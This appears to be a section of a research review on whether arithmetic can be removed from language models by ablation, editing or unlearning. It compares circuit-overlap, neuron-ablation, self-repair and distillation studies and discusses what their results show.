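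The researchers also looked for a shared mechanism in grouping, where one seemed most likely. To calculate 6 + 2 * 5, a model has to treat 2 * 5 as a unit, much as a reader of "many students study" has to group "many" with "students". They asked models which part of an expression to calculate first, and which word heads the smallest phrase in a sentence. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for expressions scored 0.57 on expressions but 0.14 on sentences, and the circuit for sentences scored 0.69 on sentences but 0.18 on expressions. This fits Varley and colleagues' findings in patients who could handle the order of operands but not of words. But the arithmetic circuit also did poorly at grouping expressions (0.36), so the models may not calculate in the orderly way that would make grammar useful.

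Some of the results are hard to interpret. The five models got only 11% to 37% of the word problems right, so the word-problem circuits provide little evidence about successful reasoning. The main scores also cover only the first token of each answer, and all the prompts were in English.

The bigger problem for anyone who wants to remove arithmetic is that the experiment keeps a circuit and disables everything else, so it doesn't test what happens when that circuit is deleted. If verb agreement needs ten connections and the arithmetic circuit contains only two of them, the arithmetic circuit alone would score about zero on agreement, but deleting those two connections might still ruin agreement. Kisako and colleagues suspect that a few important connections serve several tasks, which would also explain why some circuits with little overlap can partly perform each other's tasks.

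Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared circuits for five "formal" tasks, which test whether a model gets the form of language right, with circuits for five "functional" ones, such as reasoning and recalling facts. In five models, they found little overlap between the two groups, but they also found little overlap among the formal tasks, so no single set of connections could be called the language circuit.

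When Hanna and colleagues tested whether one circuit could do another's task, the two groups did differ. Formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and functional circuits showed the reverse. In the table above, however, the circuit for naming categories scores just 0.07 on verb agreement, though both are language tasks. A score near zero from the arithmetic circuit is therefore less striking than it looks. For the same reason, a model that passes one grammar test after an ablation may have lost another language ability.

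### Ablating reasoning neurons and testing language

Han and colleagues tested how removing neurons important for one task affects other tasks, which circuit comparisons can't show. Their August 2026 study covered 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning (does a rubber duck float?) and social reasoning (how does someone feel after losing a competition?). They ablated the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons that mattered most for one task, about 1,300 to 2,500 per model, and measured accuracy on each of the others.

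The table gives the average loss in percentage points over six models.

| Domain | Its own neurons ablated: loss on its other tasks | Its own neurons ablated: loss in other domains | Other domains' neurons ablated: loss on its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

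Language and formal reasoning show a double dissociation. Ablating the neurons for either one hurts that ability far more than anything else. A difference in difficulty can't explain this, since the models were about equally accurate in both domains before ablation. Scores on the language tasks fell by less than half a point when neurons from the other three domains were ablated.

But "formal reasoning" is broader than arithmetic. It covers nine tasks with sums or equations, four with logic, and seven with code and simple algorithms, and the averages don't separate them. A neuron that matters for 132 − 129 might matter just as much for a syllogism. The results support the idea that language would survive ablating arithmetic neurons, but not that verbal logic would.

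The size of the loss also depends heavily on the type of ablation. Han and colleagues mostly used activation patching between similar problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, which pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered accuracy in formal reasoning by 32.9 points, while replacing the same neurons' activations with their averages lowered it by 8.0 and setting them to zero lowered it by 6.2. All three methods largely spared the other domains, so the finding that the loss is selective holds up. But a developer who deleted these neurons would lower accuracy by only about 6.2 points, which is far from removing the skill.

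Ablating more neurons does more damage, but it also makes the damage less selective. In the same model, averaged over the four domains, the losses were as follows:

| Neurons ablated | Loss within the domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

The intended loss nearly triples from the first row to the last, while the collateral loss grows about fourteenfold. Neurons near the top of the ranking are fairly specialised, and they become more general-purpose further down.

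### An edit that hurt arithmetic and spared logic

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on verbal logic. The researchers edited OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, to stop it from reciting passages of that data. The edit worked, but as a side effect it damaged the model's arithmetic.

The edit relies on loss curvature. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and its curvature measures how sharply it rises when the weights move a little in some direction. If many texts depend on a direction, moving the weights along it raises the average loss a lot. A memorised passage may depend heavily on a direction that hardly any other text depends on, so the average loss is almost flat along that direction. Deleting the flat directions should therefore remove memorised passages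 and keep what the model uses across many texts.

To find these directions, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each feed-forward matrix $W$ that they wanted to edit, they worked out which patterns $v_j$ were common in its input, and which patterns $u_i$ in its output affected the loss. They then wrote the matrix as a sum of pieces, one for every pair of patterns:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad \text{curvature}_{ij} \approx \lambda_i \mu_j$$

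Here $C_{ij}$ is the amount of each piece in the matrix, $\mu_j$ is the strength of the input pattern, and $\lambda_i$ is the sensitivity of the loss to the output pattern. A piece has low curvature if its input pattern is rare or its output seldom matters. The researchers kept the highest-curvature pieces until they had at least 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. If a matrix had four pieces with curvatures of 50, 20, 20 and 10, they would keep the 50 and one of the 20s.

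They applied this to two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25. The original model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised passages word for word, and the edited model could complete 3.4%. On other tests, the edited model kept these shares of its original performance:

| Type of test | Share kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied (open-book) | 93–99% |
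| Questions about facts from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |

The drop in mathematics could in principle be what any damage of this size does to an exact skill. Merullo and colleagues also tested an existing method called Balanced Subnet, which learns which feed-forward weights to delete so that the model fails on memorised passages and still predicts other text. On a general measure of text prediction, it did about as much harm as the curvature edit, so it makes a useful control. These are the accuracies on some individual tests:

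| Test | Original | Curvature edit | Balanced Subnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Counting objects in a list | 62.4% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| True-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Working out the order of three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% | 56.8% |
| Correct order of adjectives | 77.2% | 72.8% | 58.8% |

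The curvature edit lowered the model's score by 17.6 points on multi-step arithmetic and 4.4 on adjective order. Balanced Subnet lowered it by 2.0 points on arithmetic and 18.4 on adjective order. These results look like another double dissociation, this time between arithmetic and a piece of English grammar, and neither general damage nor difficulty explains it well. The dissociation is imperfect, and some of the language losses under Balanced Subnet may occur because it can make the model repeat the word "measure" when the input resembles a memorised passage.

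In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model's reasoning was correct and matched the original model's, with 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse. Its only error was in the last sum, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues note that not all of the edited model's solutions stay this close to the original's.

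On a test of formal fallacies, the original model scored 54.0% and the edited one 52.0%. This is weak evidence that logical reasoning survives, because guessing would give about 50% and the original model had little ability to lose. Other tests give stronger evidence. Accuracy on puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth went from 82.4% to 82.8%, and accuracy on ordering five objects from verbal clues stayed at 40.4%, where guessing gives 20%.

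Ablation reduces accuracy on verbal reasoning tasks that involve hidden arithmetic. One test asks whether a list of steps and turns leads back to the starting point, which usually requires adding up the steps in each direction. Accuracy fell from 70.8% to 62.4%. Guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%, so the model lost about 40% of its advantage over guessing. Similarly, on harder exam questions, the mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score barely changed (26.1% to 26.3%).

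The edit impaired the model's recall of facts as well as its arithmetic. The model lost 13 points on trivia questions without a source, with the largest losses on rare facts. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%, while accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. This weakens the idea that removing a skill is quite different from removing a fact. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many sums, or that exact calculation may need directions that the model rarely uses for other text. Their results don't distinguish between these explanations. The second is compatible with either many small rules or a precise mechanism like the clock.

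The edit only partly removed arithmetic. The model kept about two-thirds of its score on GSM8K and 40% of its score on multi-step arithmetic. But the researchers chose the layers and the threshold to suppress recitation, and an edit designed to hurt arithmetic might remove more of it. Their accidental finding is still some of the best evidence that a model can get worse at calculating without getting worse at reasoning in words.

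### What general damage looks like

An ablation that removes too much of a model's language ability will also remove its arithmetic. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and identified the units that responded most strongly to the sentences. (A unit here is one coordinate of the residual stream after a layer, not a neuron.) They then ablated the top 1% of units in ten models.

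Ablating the language units made language performance collapse. Intact models continue "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language units, Mistral-7B continued with "fox" and a string of "fool"s, though it finished the sentence normally when a random 1% of its units were ablated instead. Ablating even 0.125% of the units clearly lowered scores on three sets of language tests, while ablating the same number of random units made little difference.

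These units respond more to sentences than to equations or code, but AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that a model without them can't do any task posed in words because it no longer understands the question. People with aphasia differ from such a model. Varley and colleagues' patients could look at a sum on paper without using grammar, whereas a language model receives everything as text.

This probably doesn't contradict the finding that ablating language neurons barely affects reasoning, because the two studies targeted different kinds of units. Han and colleagues chose neurons that help a model decide between two forms, such as "stand" and "stands". Ablating them affects grammar, but a model can get those forms wrong and still understand what it reads. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose units that respond to sentences in general and removed ten times as large a share of them, which probably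 affects reading.

The same method did not work well for arithmetic. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units that responded more to hard sums than to easy ones, both written in words, and ablated the top 1%. They expected performance to fall most on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, but only three of the ten models clearly showed this pattern. Evidently, either the units that are active during a calculation are not always necessary for it, or 1% was the wrong proportion to remove.

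Random damage affects language differently. Roll and colleagues collected 112,426 outputs from lesioned models of about a billion parameters and had another language model check them for symptoms that clinicians look for in aphasia. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of outputs after damage to feed-forward layers and in 56.8% after damage to attention. The most common by far were getting stuck in a loop (43.4% of outputs) and wandering off topic (39.4%). One model, asked to describe a scene, wrote "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over. People with aphasia more often had trouble finding words or making their meaning clear.

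Lesions in early layers did the most harm, and lesions more than about 70% of the way through the model had almost no effect on these symptoms. If larger models are similar, this weakens some of the evidence that arithmetic lesions are selective. OLMo-2 7B has 32 layers, so the curvature edit fell just past the 70% mark, where most lesions would probably have left language intact. Many of the neurons that produce answers to sums are also in later layers, which is another reason to match random controls for depth.

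Larger models are also harder to disrupt. Roll and colleagues found no detectable symptoms in a 7-billion-parameter model after ablating a component in a single layer, and saw clear symptoms again only when they damaged several layers at once. Much of the work on arithmetic uses models of about that size and ablates far less. We should almost expect such a model to still write good English after losing ten heads, so this result is weak evidence that the heads were specific to arithmetic. A more demanding test would use tasks that are as easy to disrupt as sums, such as copying a long code exactly or following a program line by line.

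Loops are also a warning sign in the pruning results. Llama 3.2 1B got stuck repeating itself after Christ and colleagues removed its "mathematics weights", much as randomly damaged models of this size do. Roll and colleagues add that always choosing the most probable token, as they did, can make loops more common, so a fair comparison would also let the pruned model sample its answers. The edited OLMo model, by contrast, finished writing out its sheep problem without looping but reached the wrong total.

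## Is calculation removed or only blocked?

A model that fails "226 − 68 =" after an ablation may still be able to subtract. Other components may have taken over part of the calculation, so that the model gets this problem wrong but many others right. It may still compute 158 in its middle layers but fail to output it. Or it may have lost only the ability to subtract in one forward pass, and still reach 158 by counting, writing out steps or using a calculator.

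### Backup components

The best-known evidence that later layers can take over for a disrupted one comes from factual recall. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model complete factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the original answer's score. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. For the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

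Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect with single heads and ordinary text, in models including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. They compared what a head itself adds to the right token's score, its direct effect, with how far the score really moves after ablation:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

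If a head adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average. It also varied widely from token to token, and ablating a head sometimes raised the score.

Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from a second mechanism for the task. Before computing its scores, a model divides the final vector by a number that grows with the vector's size. Deleting a head usually shrinks the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and what remains has a larger effect on the scores. Rushing and Nanda estimate, with many caveats, that this accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair. Rescaling can't restore the right answer to a sum, though, because it multiplies the scores of 158, 157 and every other token by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged.

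Another source of repair is neurons that work against the head. Suppose a head adds 1 point to 158 and a later neuron responds by taking 0.7 away. Deleting the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3, yet nothing has recomputed the answer. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains self-repair in general. They had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. They weakened the one or two neurons that mattered most for the verdict, by set amounts, and measured the contribution of 81 later units. For 68 of these, the contribution followed a straight line:

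$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the main neurons' signal (1 when intact, 0 when absent, −1 when reversed), $\text{own}_r$ is what unit $r$ contributes without that signal, and $\gamma_r$ is the slope. The slope was negative for 52 units, so they counteract the main neurons even in the intact model. They do so less as the signal weakens, without anything having to switch on.

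Such opposition is common in undamaged models, and much of it occurs at number tokens. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. In text written by Llama 3.1 8B, some number and date tokens averaged more than 11 corrections, while words like "cognitive" averaged fewer than 8. The researchers suspect that numbers need more correction because their meaning depends more on context. They did not test any sums.

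Backup heads do exist, at least for copying names. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small answers "Mary", mainly through three heads. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablated all three, Mary's lead over John fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads roughly tripled their combined contribution. Holding those eight at their old outputs cut the lead by a further 0.57. To find backups without knowing them in advance, the researchers ablate each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads. They then rank the heads by how much their effect has grown, since a backup has little effect until the main heads are removed.

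These experiments on self-repair used facts, names, repeated sequences, true-or-false judgements and general text, but not arithmetic. Still, self-repair happens within a single pass, so any accuracy measured after an ablation already includes its effect. LLaMA2-7B lost 69% of its accuracy on sums when researchers ablated ten heads, so any backups it has were too weak to prevent that loss.

Backups are a more serious possibility where an ablation did little, as with single heads and multiplication in Llama-7B, or where some accuracy survived. Llama-3.1-8B still gets 24% of additions right without its 28 addition neurons. But the surviving accuracy need not come from a dormant backup. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes addition as many independent mechanisms running in parallel. If so, the mechanisms that remain after an ablation were already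 contributing before it, as they probably were when Nikankin and colleagues removed one type of rule.

Removing a model's arithmetic circuit and then searching for another could settle whether calculation is removed or only blocked. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) ran this test on the circuit that represents the difference between living and non-living things. It found no strong, compact backup, but the search could have missed one spread over many connections. In contrast, *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) found several equivalent paths to the same fact, and its search probably missed others. Arithmetic could resemble either animacy or factual retrieval.

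### Sums that never reach the output

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) shows that an answer can exist inside a model several layers before it affects the output. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors, recovered the state of an addition with over 80% accuracy from about layer 24. Applying the model's own output weights to the same vectors gave nothing useful until layer 30. An ablation between those layers could therefore leave the sum intact and only stop the model from giving it.

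Some of the ablations in the arithmetic literature may have only blocked calculation. When Yu and Ananiadou switched off late-layer neurons that promote "8", Llama-7B could no longer answer 3 + 5. But if it forms sums in its middle layers, as Llama-3.1-8B does, it may still have computed this one. After unlearning, Zhou and colleagues' model solved half as many problems as before but gave the correct short answers a higher probability. Key Space Detection is the extreme case, since it merely refuses mathematics questions.

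Ablation can also block correct answers by disrupting how a model writes. In one model in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ablating a single head cut GSM8K accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6%, while ablating random early heads barely changed it on average. But the study didn't check whether the model had stopped reasoning correctly or stopped producing answers in a usable format.

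A few experiments looked inside an ablated model. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) searched Llama-3.2-3B for the intermediate results of longer expressions. In 63.6% of 4,401 prompts, applying the output weights at some layer gave the intermediate result as the top-scoring token. Ablating attention made this happen less often, especially in layers 5, 11 and 19. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Li and colleagues' ablation made the final answer, but not the two intermediate results, hard to recover from the last token. Both findings suggest that ablating attention can disrupt the calculation itself, not only prevent its result from reaching the output.

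*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that simple probes can recover from a model's internal state both the correct sum and the answer the model is about to give. That doesn't prove the model worked out the correct sum. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, so if the vector represents 226 and 68 separately, the probe may be doing the addition itself.

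A better test would use an intact model to read the result, as Feucht and colleagues did when they swapped results between calendar questions and sums. An experimenter could ablate late neurons, run the damaged model on "26 + 32 =", and insert layer 18's output into an undamaged run on "21 + 17 =". If that run then outputs 58, the damaged model can still add and just can't output the answer. No ablation study of arithmetic seems to have done this.

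### Written steps, other formats and calculators

Nobody seems to have ablated components identified on bare sums and then systematically tested whether the model could recover by writing out steps or calling a calculator. Such a test would need to apply the ablation at every token the model generates. Many experiments ablate components only at the last token of the prompt, but a model that writes "226 − 60 = 166" runs a new forward pass for each token it adds, and the ablated components would work normally in those passes.

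The closest existing test is in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, which used simple word problems and a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The researchers identified heads that carry information from the written steps to the final answer and set them to zero. Accuracy with written steps fell from 65.6% to 0%, compared with 37.5% after ablating random heads. The damaged model produced wrong numbers, lost track of its solution, and confused the worked example with the question. Ablation can therefore break written reasoning too. But because the researchers chose the heads for their role in that reasoning, we still don't know whether it would survive the loss of the heads that matter for direct sums.

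In larger models, long written reasoning can be hard to disrupt. *Thought Anchors* (2025) ablated attention heads in a model with 1,920 of them and tested it on MATH problems. Ablating 128 heads made no significant difference, and ablating 256 caused only a small drop. With 512 ablated, accuracy was 28% when the heads seemed important for reasoning and 37% when they were controls. These weren't arithmetic heads, and the model and task differ from those in the work on LLaMA2-7B, where ablating ten heads was enough to ruin sums answered directly. Still, the contrast is a reason to test written solutions before concluding that a skill is gone.

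Counting may also use different heads depending on whether the model writes out its reasoning. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), Qwen and Gemma models counted items in long texts. Ablating a targeted set of heads made the models worse at finding the next item when they reasoned in writing. When they answered directly, ablating a broader set lowered accuracy less consistently, and accuracy was only 13% to 29% before ablation. Removing the heads for direct counting might therefore leave written counting mostly intact.

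But each written step is itself a calculation. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B two-step problems in which it had to calculate *b* from two numbers, then use *b* to calculate *a*. The study found no evidence that the model had *b* ready before it started writing, and found that it computed *b* from the operands as it wrote. If written steps rely on the same components as direct sums, ablating those components should damage both. Merullo and colleagues' edited OLMo model, for example, planned its sheep problem correctly in writing but still got the last sum wrong.

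Whether written steps help then depends on how well the damaged model handles very easy sums, since errors compound over several steps.

Rewording the problem is probably a less effective way around the ablation, at least in Llama 3 models. Naganna and colleagues found that problems written as symbols, stories and Python code depend on many of the same neurons, and Feucht and colleagues found that their 28 neurons also matter for rephrased questions. But neither study changed how the numbers are tokenized. Writing 226 as "2 2 6" would split it into three tokens and might force the model to work digit by digit.

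A calculator is the most promising route because the model only has to write the right expression and copy the result. Cheng and colleagues studied the internal workings of models answering word problems. Their evidence suggests that a model first infers the operation, such as "+" from "buys", and then computes 5 + 3 later in the same pass. An ablation that affects only the later stage should leave the model able to send "5 + 3" to a calculator. The model would then still get most answers right, despite having lost mental arithmetic.

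One experiment could cover all of these routes. An experimenter would zero the 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B at every token and give the model the same few hundred additions in several ways: directly, with written steps, with spaced digits, by counting on in ones, and with a calculator. The controls would be the intact model and a copy with 28 other neurons from the same layer zeroed. Checking each written line would distinguish wrong sums from failures to follow the steps. If written steps restored nearly all of the accuracy, the ablation would have removed only one-pass addition. If the model got even 3 + 4 wrong with written steps but answered correctly with the calculator, the ablation would have removed calculation and left the model's understanding of the problem intact.

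### A twin that never learned to multiply

An experimenter who removes a skill from an existing model can't know how that model would behave if it had never had the skill. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, solved this by training both versions themselves. One 300-million-parameter model learned from English text and problems in all four arithmetic operations. A second model had the same design, but extra English text replaced all its multiplication and division problems. The problems were written as equations and short stories. Addition and subtraction used operands from 1 to 50, multiplication used numbers up to 20, and no division left a remainder.

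The researchers then tried to make the first model forget multiplication and division and keep addition and subtraction. They did this by further training, not by ablation. GradDiff applies gradient ascent to the unwanted problems. MaxEnt pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability on those problems. RMU pushes the model's internal vectors in a random direction. All three also train the model to preserve addition and subtraction. These are the results at the settings with the best balance:

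| Model | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| After GradDiff | 81.5% | 1.5% |
| After MaxEnt | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| After RMU | 61.5% | 6.8% |

By the usual standard, GradDiff and MaxEnt succeeded because they greatly reduced accuracy on the target task and only slightly reduced it elsewhere. But GradDiff was very sensitive to its settings. With a slightly smaller step size, the model still got 83.3% of multiplications and divisions right, and with a larger one, it got only 18.3% of additions and subtractions right.

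Lee and colleagues also trained the full model to copy its twin's output probabilities on English text and all four kinds of problem until the two behaved almost identically. The retrained model failed at multiplication in the same way as a model that had never learned it. But with a little further training on multiplication and division, it regained both much faster than the twin learned them. A model with random weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned the two operations about as slowly as the twin.

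So two models can give the same answers even if one still contains most of what it needs to multiply, and a low score can't distinguish them. It's also unclear how low the score should be, because a model that never learned division may still get 6 / 3 right by luck or by using what it learned about addition. The twin provides a baseline for both the answers and the ease of learning. A score well below the twin's would suggest that the model detects such problems and avoids the right answers.

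The experiment used only factors up to 20, which give 400 ordered pairs. The model probably saw most of them many times in training, so it may have memorised a times table instead of learning a procedure. Another limit is that the model is far smaller than those in most ablation studies, though this means a useful follow-up would take little compute. Someone could find the multiplication neurons in the full model, delete them, and compare the result with the twin. No ablation study of arithmetic has made this kind of comparison so far.

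### Does finding the mechanism help to remove it?

Finding the heads and neurons that do arithmetic helps with removing the skill only if knowing where a skill is makes it easier to remove. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) cast doubt on this for facts. The study located facts by causal tracing, which means garbling the subject of a sentence, restoring the model's original activity in one place and checking whether the right answer returns. It then edited facts at various layers. After accounting for the choice of layer, the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance in how well the edits worked.

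*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) found that unlearning was more robust when it targeted the components that look up a fact. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), the method finds these components with probes or path patching and fine-tunes only them. This is compatible with the earlier, less favourable result, because causal tracing can pick out places that merely carry a fact, while *Mechanistic Unlearning* targeted the components that retrieve it.

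This distinction also applies to arithmetic. Patching shows large effects for the heads that supply the operands, the neurons that combine them and the late neurons that promote the answer, but only ablating the neurons that combine the operands would remove the calculation itself. Ablating the heads would cut off its input, and ablating the late neurons would keep its result from reaching the output.

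Another explanation for the 2023 result applies only partly to arithmetic. A later layer can overwrite "Paris" with "Rome", so an edit can succeed far from where the model stores the fact. No single output could replace a subtraction procedure, because the answer depends on the operands. But to remove a skill, an edit only has to make the model fail, and damage at almost any point in the computation can do that. Precise localisation is therefore probably not needed to stop a model from subtracting, though it should matter more for preserving the model's other abilities.

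Later work on dangerous knowledge supports this. *CLUE* (2025) found that methods that change only selected parts of a model preserved its other abilities much better than methods that fine-tune all of it. The benefit looks smaller for mathematics. When Zhou and colleagues restricted unlearning to 96 attention matrices, choosing them by their ranking worked only slightly better than choosing them at random.

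The overlap between a skill and others may limit how cleanly any method can remove it. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and changed only the model. All three methods did less damage to other knowledge in models that kept different knowledge more separate. By that logic, addition should be fairly easy to remove without harming grammar, but much harder to remove without harming subtraction or counting months, which use many of the same neurons.

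It is also hard to check whether a localisation method has found the right place. *LACUNA* (2026) notes that checking one method against another would be circular, because the two could agree and both be wrong. It instead chooses where a model will store certain knowledge before training the model on it. Arithmetic could be tested similarly, by confining multiplication to chosen neurons during training and then checking whether patching finds them.

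Finally, the components responsible for a skill may change during further training. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found that localisation helps with unlearning biological facts, which depend mainly on feed-forward layers. It was less reliable for unlearning how to continue repeated sequences, a skill that depends mainly on attention, because the circuit changed substantially as the model was updated. Arithmetic depends on both kinds of component. Deleting neurons avoids the problem, since no training follows. But anyone who removes arithmetic by further training, or retrains the model after an ablation, would have to repeat the search, because different heads may then handle the operands.
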